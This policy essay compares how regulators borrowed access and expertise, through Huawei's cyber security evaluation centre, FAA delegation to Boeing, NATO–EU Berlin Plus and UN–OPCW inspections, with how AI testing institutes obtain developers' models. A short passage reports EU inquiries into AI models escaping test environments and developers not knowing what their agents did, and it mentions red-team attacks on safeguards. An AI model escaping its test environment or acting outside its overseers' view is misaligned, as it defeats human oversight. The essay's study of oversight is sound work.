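Huawei's headquarters had been giving the centre only some of the source code for its products. The company then sent all the code again, and every new package contained more code than the old one, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*. The cause may have been poor record-keeping rather than concealment, but either way the centre had been judging products from incomplete evidence. It had done so even though its staff were free of interference from Huawei and Ernst & Young had found no problems of high or medium priority in those years.

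The centre also could not show that the code it examined was the code running in British networks. Programmers write source code, and a build process turns it into a binary, the file that a machine runs. A tester can confirm that the two match by building the binary from the source and comparing it with the one on sale. The centre tried this with four products and found that Huawei's build process was so disorderly that the same source code did not reliably produce the same binary. By the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, the centre had managed a repeatable build for one product, but no British phone company had been able to install that version.

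AI testers have the same problem when they can't confirm that the checkpoint they tested is the model on sale.

The centre also found serious faults in the code. In 2018 it reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to phone companies. Many were basic mistakes, and some had survived from earlier versions of the same products. Huawei proposed to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, which the board described as a budget for activities not yet specified. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

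| Year of work | Product evaluations | What the board concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | Only limited assurance that Huawei and its customers had dealt with the risks |
| 2018 | 39 | Limited assurance; no material progress on earlier problems |
| 2019 | 42 | Limited assurance; limited progress |
| 2020 | 24, during the pandemic | Good progress on specific faults; no overall improvement in the quality of the software |

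The board could give even limited assurance only because officials understood the defects fairly well from the centre's work. The NCSC regarded the discoveries as a sign that the arrangement was working. That view has some merit, because a company-owned laboratory repeatedly embarrassed its owner and the government published the results. However, finding faults did not give the board the power to make Huawei repair them. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* still described Huawei's plans for its underlying problems as inadequate. Huawei did better with specific faults, and in 2020 it fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported.

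Outside events threatened the centre's future more than Huawei did. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei, including the centre, on a trade blacklist, which made the centre less productive. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company that was not on the list, which the board called the only way to keep it running. By then the NCSC had advised phone companies to stop buying certain Huawei products, because tighter American rules would make it harder to vouch for them. Uncertainty about a new British telecoms law also led to a contractual problem that limited which products the NCSC could test, and the board objected that no contract should restrict that choice.

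### Aircraft makers' employees as inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before airlines can fly it, but it doesn't do all the checking itself. The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer proposes how it will show that the design meets each of the FAA's published safety rules.
2. The FAA decides which checks to make itself and which to delegate.
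3. For the delegated checks, employees of the manufacturer who have authority to act for the FAA examine the drawings and test results and decide whether they comply.
4. The FAA supervises these employees and issues the certificate.

The employees represent the FAA, but the manufacturer pays their salaries and decides their promotions. At the time of the crashes described below, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

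The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and some of the FAA engineers responsible for checking the aircraft did not know this.

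In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (House Transportation Committee, 2020), the committee blamed Boeing's mistaken technical assumptions and lack of openness, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the findings, so they are not the agreed view of both parties.

The committee listed "conflicted representation" among the main causes. Some Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of safety concerns but did not pass them on to the agency. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that the FAA also sometimes overruled its own technical experts. Good Morning America reported the committee's finding that Boeing had not classified MCAS as critical to safety, which helped the company avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training.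 The FAA therefore depended on Boeing to tell it which parts of the aircraft deserved attention.

A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities criticised the delegation in October 2019. It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it properly, and saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of the employees doing the FAA's work. But in January 2020 a committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported that delegation was appropriate and effective, and that the FAA should improve it rather than abandon it.

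### The defence of delegation and the 2020 reform

Delegation has a strong practical defence. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any official could, and the FAA can't employ a specialist for every component a manufacturer might invent. Daniel Elwell, then the acting head of the FAA, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. His successor, Stephen Dickson, said in December 2019 that the system wasn't broken but could be better. Commercial flying had also become very safe under the same system.

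The defence works better for routine checks than for new features like MCAS. Engineers know from thousands of aircraft how wing brackets fail, so an FAA official can check a manufacturer's work on a bracket against a long record. An official reviewing a new piece of software has much less to compare it with and needs to understand it directly. The FAA could have kept the unusual work for itself and delegated the rest, but it would first have had to identify which work was unusual.

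In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but changed its terms through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and to give those employees FAA advisers to consult. Manufacturers may not interfere with these employees' work, and they must disclose safety-critical information about their aircraft, including information about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates checks on critical features that depend on those assumptions.

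The law addressed the FAA's dependence on Boeing's choices, but Boeing still paid the inspectors. An expert panel that the law created reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, the opportunities for retaliation against inspectors. Managers could still affect their pay and their ranking for layoffs.

### Skill, money and disclosure in AI testing

AI testing institutes are in some ways more independent than either of these arrangements. UK AISI employs its own researchers, and governments rather than developers pay the staff of both UK AISI and CAISI. But a public body still depends to some extent on a developer's money whenever the developer gives it free computing power.

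Skill varies between institutions. UK AISI's attacks on OpenAI's safeguards went well beyond what an outsider could have done by reading the company's documents. CAISI has a much smaller budget and would find it harder to question a developer's account of its own model. The FAA's experience suggests that a few good specialists at headquarters may not be enough, since they can only examine the problems that reach them.

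Public bodies depend most on what developers choose to show them. The European AI Office has begun to use its power to demand information, but there is no public sign that it has run its own evaluation of a closed model. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In some of the requests, the Office asked developers how they protected their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release.

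The answers did not give the Commission a full picture. On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many times their models had escaped from test environments, which models had done so and which cases had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies did report incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

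She added that developers themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This is a more basic problem than Boeing's silence about MCAS, because a company with a duty to disclose still can't report what it doesn't know. A regulator could inspect the monitoring records itself or require better monitoring. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading developers. These teams could look for gaps as well as ask about them, but they would still need engineers who understood the developer's systems.

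### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute unrelated to testing can also put an access agreement at risk. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that this label had historically been for foreign adversaries.

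The courts have disagreed about parts of the dispute. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, issued a temporary injunction on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She rejected the argument that the company retained secret access to models deployed in national-security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different legal rule. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

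There is no public evidence that the dispute stopped the testing of Anthropic's models. The president's order, read literally, might have covered CAISI, and nobody has said publicly whether CAISI paused its work in the month before the injunction. If it did, the pause seems to have been short, since CAISI had renegotiated its agreement with Anthropic by May. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* reports that the company worked with the American government on testing Mythos and introducing it in sensitive departments. Judge Lin noted that officials were still discussing how to use Mythos while calling its developer a security risk.

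The September ruling could later cause trouble for classified testing under Executive Order 14409. The NSA leads much of that testing and is part of the Pentagon, so Anthropic, which is fighting the Pentagon in court, might be less willing to lend it an unreleased model. The NSA would still have good reason to examine a product that the Pentagon distrusts, since testing a model for dangers is different from using it for defence work. Anthropic and the NSA could protect the tests by agreeing that neither a contract dispute nor a lawsuit would suspend them.

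### Europe's access to Mythos

There is no public sign that the AI Office obtained Claude Mythos Preview. ENISA eventually got access to the later Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic had released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

The American government was responsible for some of the delay. TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model* relays a Bloomberg report that White House officials, citing security concerns, had rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more organisations. European officials travelled to San Francisco in May to negotiate. By early June Anthropic had offered ENISA access, apparently with American approval, which the company needed according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă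 artificială*. Later that month an American export order shut ENISA out, while some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*).

The EU and Anthropic have not published the terms. Mediafax reports that one question still unsettled in June was how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model. This would be sensitive for any agency searching its own networks for flaws with a model on someone else's servers, because the developer might learn about the flaws too. It is also unclear whether ENISA may pass its findings to the AI Office.

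The EU had obtained OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, so months of negotiation were not inevitable. But with Mythos, as with the Huawei centre, the regulator depended on a third party's cooperation. An agreement between ENISA and Anthropic couldn't make the US government lift a restriction, though it could require Anthropic to give notice of a new one.

### Public ownership of test facilities

A public body that owned its laboratory, computers and tests would be harder to shut out. It could keep its test questions secret from developers, use the same tests on every company's models and store complete records without asking permission. It would also keep its specialists when an agreement ended. The Huawei centre had to change its legal owner to keep operating under American sanctions, whereas a government laboratory would not have been blacklisted.

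The main objection is cost. The Huawei centre needed 39 people to examine one manufacturer's products, so staffing a similar centre for each of five AI developers would take 195. If each cost $200,000 a year, a low assumption for this kind of expert, staff alone would cost $39 million a year, excluding computers. That is nearly four times CAISI's reported budget. UK AISI, with about eight times CAISI's budget, could afford the staff more easily. But Isambard-AI, the British supercomputer that the institute can use, cost £225 million to build, and chips of this kind become outdated within a few years.

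A publicly owned laboratory is also of limited use without models to test. Developers would have to send it their weights, and a building that held several companies' weights would attract spies. When the Huawei centre moved to new premises in 2018, the British government and Huawei's headquarters both inspected the building, and Huawei approved it to hold all of the company's source code. A company may therefore agree to store valuable secrets outside its own offices if it has a say in the security. However, Huawei owned the centre, and AI developers may trust a government-owned building less.

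Ownership brings responsibility as well, as UK AISI found in July 2026 when the poorly secured test environment was its own.

Governments should probably own the parts they can reuse with every developer, especially the staff, the secret tests and enough computing power to run them. They could keep borrowing weights, monitoring systems and engineers, which are specific to each company and expensive or impossible to copy. If governments wanted the industry to pay, they could charge developers a compulsory fee and let the testing body decide how to spend it, as some bank regulators do. That would be safer than the Huawei arrangement, in which the centre had to agree its budget with the company.

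### Where the comparison breaks down

Aviation has detailed rules that a design either meets or does not. Network equipment has fewer, but engineers broadly agree on what counts as a security flaw, and the Huawei centre could check objectively whether source code matched a binary. AI evaluators have no comparable agreement on how much testing is enough or which results should stop a release. Martino Lena argues that access alone won't settle this, and proposes a public classification of the choices developers make, such as when they stop testing. The proposal would require developers to disclose these choices but would not restrict them.

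Without such standards, copying the FAA's system would be risky. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA at least had a rule to check the aircraft against. An employee doing the same job at an AI developer would often have to use the developer's own definition of a safe result, and the public body would have little basis for rejecting it.

Settled standards don't guarantee safety either. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, complained that Boeing and the FAA had both considered the 737 MAX "compliant" with the rules, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Boeing later acknowledged that it had expected pilots to react faster than they did. The rules had not protected passengers from that wrong assumption, and AI developers have to make many more assumptions about how people will use their models.

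Regulators also had more power over companies in the older cases. Boeing could not sell an airliner without the FAA's certificate, and Huawei risked losing the British market if it stopped cooperating. CAISI and UK AISI have no such power over a model's release. The AI Office can restrict a model in Europe, so its position is closest to the FAA's.

AI models also change much faster. The NCSC wanted the Huawei centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. Anthropic went from the Mythos preview to Mythos 5.1 in five months, so an institute on that two-year timetable would miss most models.

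## The Berlin Plus arrangements between NATO and the European Union

A public body that borrows from another public body usually avoids the conflict of interest that regulators had with Huawei and Boeing, because it is not testing the lender's products. But the lender may still refuse, or need its assets back. The best-known case of such borrowing is Berlin Plus, a set of arrangements that NATO and the European Union completed in March 2003. They let the EU run its own military operations with NATO's planners, headquarters and equipment. The EU has done this twice, in what is now North Macedonia for less than nine months in 2003, and in Bosnia and Herzegovina since December 2004.

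### What each side wanted

European governments wanted to be able to act when the United States preferred to stay out. They had failed to prevent or end the wars in Yugoslavia in the 1990s. In December 1998 France and Britain declared that the EU needed "the capacity for autonomous action", as NATO recounts in its 2006 handbook. A year later the EU set a goal of being able by 2003 to send up to 60,000 troops abroad and keep them there for at least a year.

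The EU had almost no means of commanding such a force. Rittimann (2021), a general who then headed the NATO Defense College, writes in *Operation Althea and the virtues of the Berlin Plus Agreement* that the EU had no defence staff fit to plan or conduct an operation at the end of the Yugoslav wars. At their Nice summit in December 2000, EU leaders concluded that the EU also needed better air and sea transport for demanding operations, and "serious efforts" to get more strategic intelligence. The summit's papers are collected by EUISS, the EU's security research institute.

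NATO's members wanted to avoid paying for a second set of headquarters. Countries that belonged to both organisations had only one set of forces, which they could assign to either. The American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, had set three conditions in 1998: the EU should not drift away from NATO (decoupling), copy its structures (duplication) or disadvantage NATO members outside the EU (discrimination). Turkey had particular reason to care about discrimination because a future EU operation might take place close to its borders.

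Lending assets was a way to satisfy both sides. NATO's foreign ministers had agreed in Berlin in 1996 to make assets available to the Western European Union, a smaller defence organisation that then acted for the EU. At its Washington summit in 1999, NATO decided to develop these arrangements for the EU itself, which is why "Plus" was added to the name.

### Dates and public texts

Accounts of Berlin Plus give different dates because the parties agreed it in stages. On 13 December 2002 the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, adopted decisions on supporting EU operations, which the secretary general announced in *Statement by the Secretary General* (2002). Three days later the two organisations issued a joint declaration (NATO, 2002), which confirms the EU's access to NATO's planners but contains no procedure for borrowing anything else.

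NATO and the EU were supposed to settle the details by 1 March 2003, according to IAI's *Observatory on European defence, December 2002* (2002), but they finished about two weeks late. They signed an agreement on classified information in Athens on 14 March (NATO, 2003). On 17 March NATO's secretary general and his EU counterpart exchanged the letters that completed the package. The political agreement therefore dates from December, but the EU could not borrow NATO's assets until March.

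Most of the package is secret. In May 2003 a British MP asked for the texts, and the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, replied that the parties had exchanged the letters and most of the implementing documents in confidence (Hansard, 2003). He released only the agreement on classified information and a paper on how the EU would develop its military capabilities. Outsiders therefore know that procedures exist for the release, monitoring, return and recall of NATO's assets, but not what the procedures are.

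The best public guide to the Berlin Plus arrangements is the proposal that the EU made at Nice in 2000, more than two years before the final deal. It is much more detailed than anything published since, but a British minister described it as a set of "suggestions" (Hansard, 2001), and NATO may have changed any part of it.

Lawyers generally regard Berlin Plus as a political commitment. In *EU and NATO*, Mariani and Genini (2023) conclude that the agreement on classified information is the only binding text between the two organisations, because the rest is secret and was concluded by the EU's High Representative rather than its Council. The secrecy is weak evidence, since governments can also keep binding agreements secret, but the choice of signatory is stronger evidence. Heiko Meiertöns, a German professor of security law, reaches the same conclusion in Völkerrechtsblog's *Moving Beyond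 “Berlin Plus”* (2025) and adds that NATO has made no legally binding promise to the EU.

### Classified information

NATO and the EU made a binding agreement about secrets before they lent each other anything. NATO had insisted on proper security since at least August 2000, when its security office declined to address a committee of the European Parliament, calling the idea "premature and somewhat inappropriate" until the EU had security arrangements that met NATO's requirements.

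The 2003 agreement follows the principle of originator control, under which whoever produced a secret decides who else may see it. It limits recipients to NATO members and to EU members that have a security agreement with NATO and take part in the Partnership for Peace, NATO's cooperation programme for non-members. Mariani and Genini note that this excludes only Cyprus. The security offices of both organisations must work out common protective measures and a procedure for suspected leaks. Neither organisation may sign a conflicting agreement.

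Some EU governments worried that NATO's standards would make the EU more secretive. That is a drawback of borrowing from a military organisation, but NATO was very unlikely to share its operational plans without an agreement on those standards.

### Assured access and presumed availability

Berlin Plus separates help that the EU can use without asking permission from help that NATO must approve each time. The EU is assured of access to NATO's planners, who can help it compare military options and then write the detailed plan for an operation that uses NATO's assets. Hoon told MPs in March 2003 that this access was "continuous and guaranteed" and that requests for planning support did not require NATO's agreement (Hansard, 2003). The Western European Union had needed approval for every request.

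For everything else, the EU has a presumption of availability. Baroness Scotland, a Foreign Office minister, explained in an earlier answer in Hansard that NATO would "in principle" be ready to provide support but would decide case by case. Experts from both organisations were to list suitable assets in advance. No list is public, but Meiertöns gives communications units and a headquarters as examples.

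A presumption can put pressure on governments even if no court can enforce it. NATO's members have said in advance that they expect to agree to EU requests for NATO assets, so a government that refuses has to explain itself to its allies. This pressure works only on governments that mind having to explain a refusal.

The EU asked for guaranteed access only to planning. When asked whether the guarantee included NATO's intelligence, another British minister replied that it referred only to planning (Hansard, 2001). Berlin Plus therefore did not guarantee the intelligence or the transport that the EU had found it lacked.

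Even the planning guarantee had limits in the Nice proposal. If NATO's planners were too busy with another operation to help the EU, the two organisations would consult, but NATO would make the final decision. If NATO was defending a member against armed attack under Article 5 of its treaty, it could refuse to provide planners or recall them, leaving the EU with whatever planning staff remained. "Assured" access therefore meant that the EU could ask for help without permission, but not that its work would take priority over NATO's.

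### NATO's deputy commander and consultation

NATO's top military commander in Europe is an American, and his deputy is a European. Under Berlin Plus, the deputy can also command an EU operation, according to NATO (2003). This gives the EU an experienced commander who already has a headquarters, and it gives NATO some reassurance about how the EU will use NATO's assets.

A commander who works for both NATO and the EU could receive conflicting orders. The Nice proposal dealt with this by keeping the whole chain of command under the EU's political control. The commander would report on the operation only to EU bodies, which would then keep NATO informed. The rule settles who gives him orders, but in practice a NATO officer who commands an EU operation from a NATO building will still know what he learned there when he returns to his other job.

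NATO also agreed to take EU operations into account in its defence planning, through which it works out what forces its members need. For consultation, the parties relied on a schedule from January 2001, which provided for two joint meetings of foreign ministers a year. It also provided for at least three meetings every six months between the North Atlantic Council and the Political and Security Committee, the ambassadors who oversee EU military operations.

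### From request to return

The Nice proposal sets out how the EU would borrow NATO's assets:

1. EU military staff compare ways of responding to a crisis. They can ask NATO's planners for help, through the deputy commander.
2. If an option that needs NATO's assets looks promising, the Political and Security Committee informs the North Atlantic Council.
3. Once the EU has chosen that option, experts from both sides work out which of the listed assets the operation needs.
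4. The committee sends NATO a formal request, and the Council replies.
5. Experts check whether NATO's offer matches the request. A joint meeting then confirms a package with the practical, legal and financial terms and any conditions for recall.
6. The EU appoints the commander and runs the operation. It tells NATO how it is using the assets, and sends any further request through the same procedure.
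7. When the EU wants to finish, the committee informs the North Atlantic Council and proposes to EU ministers that they end the operation. The EU then stops using the assets, which return to NATO.

The EU must have NATO's consent at steps 4 and 5, and whenever it needs something outside the original package. NATO decides by consensus, so any member can veto at these points. The EU can plan or end an operation without NATO's consent.

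The package the parties agree on in step 5 includes who pays. Neither the 2002 declaration nor NATO's published summaries give a price. In EU military operations generally, each country pays for the troops it sends, and a joint fund covers common costs such as headquarters. Since 2021 that fund has been the European Peace Facility. How much of this money goes to NATO for the use of its assets is unclear.

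Under the proposal, NATO could recall its assets to defend a member under Article 5, or for another NATO operation if the two organisations had consulted and given that operation priority. It could not recall them merely because a member disliked how the EU was running its operation, although the final terms may differ. The proposal set no notice period and did not require NATO to find a replacement. An EU commander who lost a headquarters mid-operation would need to borrow one from a member state, unless the package provided for something better.

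There is no public sign that NATO has ever recalled anything from the EU. Meiertöns points out that the two organisations have never had to compete for the same assets under Berlin Plus, so nobody knows how well the recall terms would work in a crisis.

### Concordia and Althea

On 17 March 2003, the day of the exchange of letters, the North Atlantic Council decided to end NATO's mission in Macedonia. The EU took over on 31 March with Operation Concordia, the first operation under the arrangements. Its roughly 350 personnel helped monitor the peace plan between the government and ethnic Albanian rebels. NATO extended its support in September, and the operation ended on 15 December. The two organisations also held their first joint exercise that November, on how the EU would plan an operation with NATO's assets.

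Concordia was an easy test of the arrangements because the force was tiny compared with the EU's goal of 60,000 troops, and NATO was already in the country and wanted to leave. The mission showed that the procedures worked, but not whether NATO would lend scarce assets for a large or controversial operation.

Operation Althea was more demanding. The EU took over from NATO's peacekeepers in Bosnia and Herzegovina on 2 December 2004, with about 7,000 troops. Althea's operation headquarters is at SHAPE, NATO's command in Mons, Belgium. NATO kept a smaller headquarters in Sarajevo to help with defence reform, counter-terrorism and the pursuit of war criminals.

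NATO's deputy commander led Althea at first, but NATO's *Relations with the European Union* now names SHAPE's vice-chief of staff as its commander. Brexit is probably the reason, because the deputy is usually British and British officers have not been EU citizens since 2020. The parties could solve this by appointing another officer at the same headquarters, which suggests that the arrangement depends more on SHAPE than on any particular post.

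Althea is still running. Meiertöns put its strength at about 600 in November 2025, but that figure may be out of date because the EU sent around 500 reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In September 2026, NATO and EU ambassadors reaffirmed their support for the operation under Berlin Plus, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO and EU vow to prevent security vacuum in Bosnia and Herzegovina*.

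The operation also needs a mandate from the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto it. The previous mandate was due to expire on 31 October 2026, and the Council unanimously renewed it for a year. Russia voted in favour but said it expected the mission to keep within strictly agreed limits, according to Mondo's *SB UN o BiH*. Althea has lasted almost 22 years with the continuing consent of NATO, the EU and the Security Council.

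The EU has not started another operation under Berlin Plus since 2004.

### Turkey and Cyprus

The dispute over Cyprus has limited Berlin Plus more than any other, though it has little to do with either operation. Cyprus has been divided since 1974, when Turkish troops occupied the north of the island. Turkey, which is in NATO but not the EU, does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus, which joined the EU in 2004 but is not in NATO. Turkey can block decisions in NATO, and Cyprus can block EU decisions on military operations, which require unanimity.

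Before Cyprus joined the EU, Turkey had already delayed the use of NATO's assets for Concordia by more than five months, according to Meiertöns. Rittimann attributes the long delay in putting Berlin Plus into practice to the Cyprus question. The EU made two concessions in December 2002. In the joint declaration, it promised the "fullest possible involvement" of European NATO members outside the EU. Under the Nice terms, any such country that sent a significant force to an EU operation would share in its daily management, but the EU would keep political control.

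At their Copenhagen summit that month, EU leaders also agreed to limit Berlin Plus to member states that belonged to NATO or the Partnership for Peace. This excluded Cyprus from any EU operation that used NATO's assets. Cyprus could end its exclusion by joining the Partnership for Peace and signing a security agreement, but Turkey could block its admission.

The compromise made Berlin Plus possible, but it left the EU with a member that could vote on operations it could not join. The veto has not blocked every operation. EU ministers adopted the legal act for Althea in July 2004, two months after Cyprus joined, and both organisations have supported the operation ever since. But Althea replaced a NATO mission that the alliance wanted to end. A new operation would need both Turkey and Cyprus to agree from the start.

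The dispute also restricts what the two organisations can tell each other. Cyprus sits on the EU's committees but can't receive NATO's classified information under the 2003 agreement, so the committees can't discuss that information freely with all their members present. But an EU note of September 2004, which Mariani and Genini quote, lists Turkey, a NATO member, among the non-EU countries that may receive the EU's classified information under the same agreement.

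The ambassadors have partly avoided this problem by meeting informally. According to NATO, their talks on Ukraine were informal both in 2014 and in February 2022, when Russian troops were gathering at the border. The September 2026 meeting on Althea was formal. Informal meetings are better than none, but they are a poor substitute for staff exchanging plans during a crisis.

### The EU's own headquarters

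The EU found other ways to command its operations. Several member states made national headquarters available. The EU ran an operation in the Democratic Republic of Congo from a German headquarters in Potsdam in 2006, and used a national headquarters again for Chad in 2007. In 2017 it set up a small permanent headquarters in Brussels, the Military Planning and Conduct Capability, at first to run training missions.

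Meiertöns blames the complexity of Berlin Plus, including the Turkish and Cypriot vetoes, for the turn to national headquarters. That is probably part of the reason, but the EU might have made little use of Berlin Plus even without the dispute over Cyprus. Some governments, France above all, wanted the EU to be able to act without NATO, and the operations in Africa were far from anywhere that NATO already had troops to hand over.

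Since 2016, NATO and the EU have also agreed 74 joint measures in other areas, such as cyber defence and the movement of troops across Europe. They issued the *Eleventh progress report on the implementation of the common set of proposals* (NATO, 2026) in June 2026. Little of this work requires one side to lend the other a headquarters, which may be why it has been easier.

### Assessments of Berlin Plus

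The favourable view is that Berlin Plus gave the EU a working command when it had none. Rittimann thinks the idea "made eminent sense" at the end of the 1990s because it spared the EU from duplicating NATO's assets and helped Europeans learn to run operations together. Althea supports this view, as it has survived Brexit and a change of commander, and its headquarters remains at SHAPE. But Rittimann also asks whether the arrangements are still fit for purpose.

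On the unfavourable view, the EU became dependent on NATO and has struggled to end that dependence. Speakers in the Irish parliament were already discussing the EU's reliance on NATO's infrastructure and transport in March 2001 (Oireachtas, 2001). Meiertöns argues that Berlin Plus could be seen as Europe giving up the ambition to build truly autonomous forces. He doubts that NATO's command structure could serve a Europe that had to act without the United States, because American staff support much of it. He wants the EU to build assets it can use separately, even if this means duplicating some of NATO's.

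He also argues that NATO has a "right of first refusal", because it must decline to act before the EU can borrow its assets. The public texts are less strict, allowing lending for operations in which NATO as a whole "is not engaged" without requiring a formal refusal first. The difference is small in practice, because NATO members that wanted to run an operation themselves could withhold the assets.

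Each view is right about a different period. Berlin Plus let the EU run military operations in Macedonia and Bosnia years before it could have built an equivalent headquarters. The arrangements have been much less useful since, and the EU eventually paid for some of the duplication that they were meant to avoid. Borrowing from NATO worked best as a way to start quickly, and it would have worked better if the EU had started earlier on its own replacement for the parts that others could block.

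### Berlin Plus and AI testing

None of these accounts of Berlin Plus discusses AI testing, so the parallels in the table are suggestions. Where the final terms are secret, the table gives the EU's proposal from 2000.

| Clause | Under Berlin Plus | Question for an AI access agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information | A binding agreement; whoever produced a secret controls its release | Who decides who may see the model, the test questions and the results? |
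| Assured access | The EU can use NATO's planners without asking for approval each time | What can the public body use without the developer's permission for each test? |
| Presumed availability | NATO expects to lend other assets but decides case by case | What needs separate approval, and what reasons justify a refusal? |
| Advance list | Experts identify suitable assets before a crisis (2000 proposal) | Have the parties listed the models, tools and staff before a test becomes urgent? |
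| Defence planning | NATO takes EU operations into account when planning its forces | Does the developer leave time and computing power for outside tests before a release? |
| Command | A NATO officer can command but reports to the EU (2000 proposal) | If the developer's engineers help run a test, who directs their work? |
| Monitoring | The EU tells NATO how it is using the assets (2000 proposal) | How much can the developer learn about the tests from its own records? |
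| Payment | The parties settle it for each operation (2000 proposal) | Who pays for computing power and staff, and can costs cut a test short? |
| Recall | For NATO's collective defence, or for another operation given priority after consultation (2000 proposal) | When can the developer withdraw a model during a test, and with how much notice? |
| Return | The EU ends its use of the assets and informs NATO (2000 proposal) | What must the tester delete, and what may it keep to support its findings? |
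| Consultation | Regular meetings of ambassadors and ministers | Who settles a dispute before it stops the testing? |
| Excluded members | Cyprus cannot take part or receive NATO's secrets | Which agencies or allied institutes may not see the results? |

The distinction between assured access and presumed availability would be the easiest part of Berlin Plus to copy. A developer could promise a public body permanent access to its released models with the filters off, and decide separately on unreleased checkpoints or white-box access. The public body could then do its routine work without negotiating access each time, and the developer would keep control over its most sensitive material. None of the published British memoranda makes this distinction.

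A closed list of reasons for recall would also be useful. A developer could reserve the right to suspend a test if someone stole the tester's login details or if the model began attacking real systems, but not because the early results were embarrassing.

The comparison fails, however, on the most important point, which is the lender's incentive to interfere. The EU borrows NATO's headquarters to keep the peace in Bosnia, and NATO has no commercial stake in what the EU finds there. A developer lends a model to people who may conclude that it is too dangerous to release. The developer therefore has a commercial reason to interfere with their work, and Berlin Plus has no clause to prevent this.

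The organisations also have 23 members in common. When NATO lends a headquarters to the EU, most of the governments that approve the loan benefit from it, and they fund both organisations. A developer's shareholders have no such stake in a government institute. Lending was difficult even between organisations with mostly the same members, so goodwill alone is unlikely to sustain an agreement between a public body and a company.

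NATO needs a right of recall because a headquarters that is busy with a war can't also run a peacekeeping operation. A developer, by contrast, can serve the same model to a testing institute and to its customers at once. It may run short of computing power or engineers, but such a shortage would more often justify slowing a test than ending it.

The Turkish veto has a closer parallel in AI testing, where a government outside the borrowing body can also interrupt access, as the White House did while the EU was negotiating for Mythos. Turkey was a member of NATO, which was lending the assets, so the EU knew in advance that it needed Turkey's consent and could bargain for it. But a developer's own government is not a party to an agreement between the developer and a foreign institute, and the institute may not learn of that government's objection until the model fails to arrive.

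## Other agreements between public bodies: chemical weapons, nuclear safeguards and AI institutes

Two older arrangements are closer to a testing body's use of borrowed infrastructure than NATO's loan of a headquarters to the EU, because their purpose is to find something out rather than to run an operation. The United Nations has investigated chemical attacks with inspectors and laboratories from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shares inspectors, cameras and laboratories with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. AI institutes in the United States, Britain and other countries have also worked together since 2024, but they have mostly shared methods and results.

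### Chemical weapons inspectors on loan

The UN Secretary-General can investigate reports of a chemical attack but has no permanent corps of chemical inspectors. The OPCW, which monitors the Chemical Weapons Convention, has one. The UN and the OPCW concluded a relationship agreement in 2000, which entered into force in 2001, according to the OPCW. Under the agreement (OPCW, 2000), the OPCW must put its resources at the Secretary-General's disposal if he asks for them in cases of alleged use that involve a state outside the Convention or territory that no member state controls. The International Peace Institute (2017) traces this duty to an annex of the Convention, so the OPCW's members accepted it when they joined.

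The OPCW therefore has to lend mainly in cases it has no power to investigate itself. If someone alleges an attack in a member state, it can investigate under its own procedures. This makes the two organisations less likely to want the same inspectors for rival investigations.

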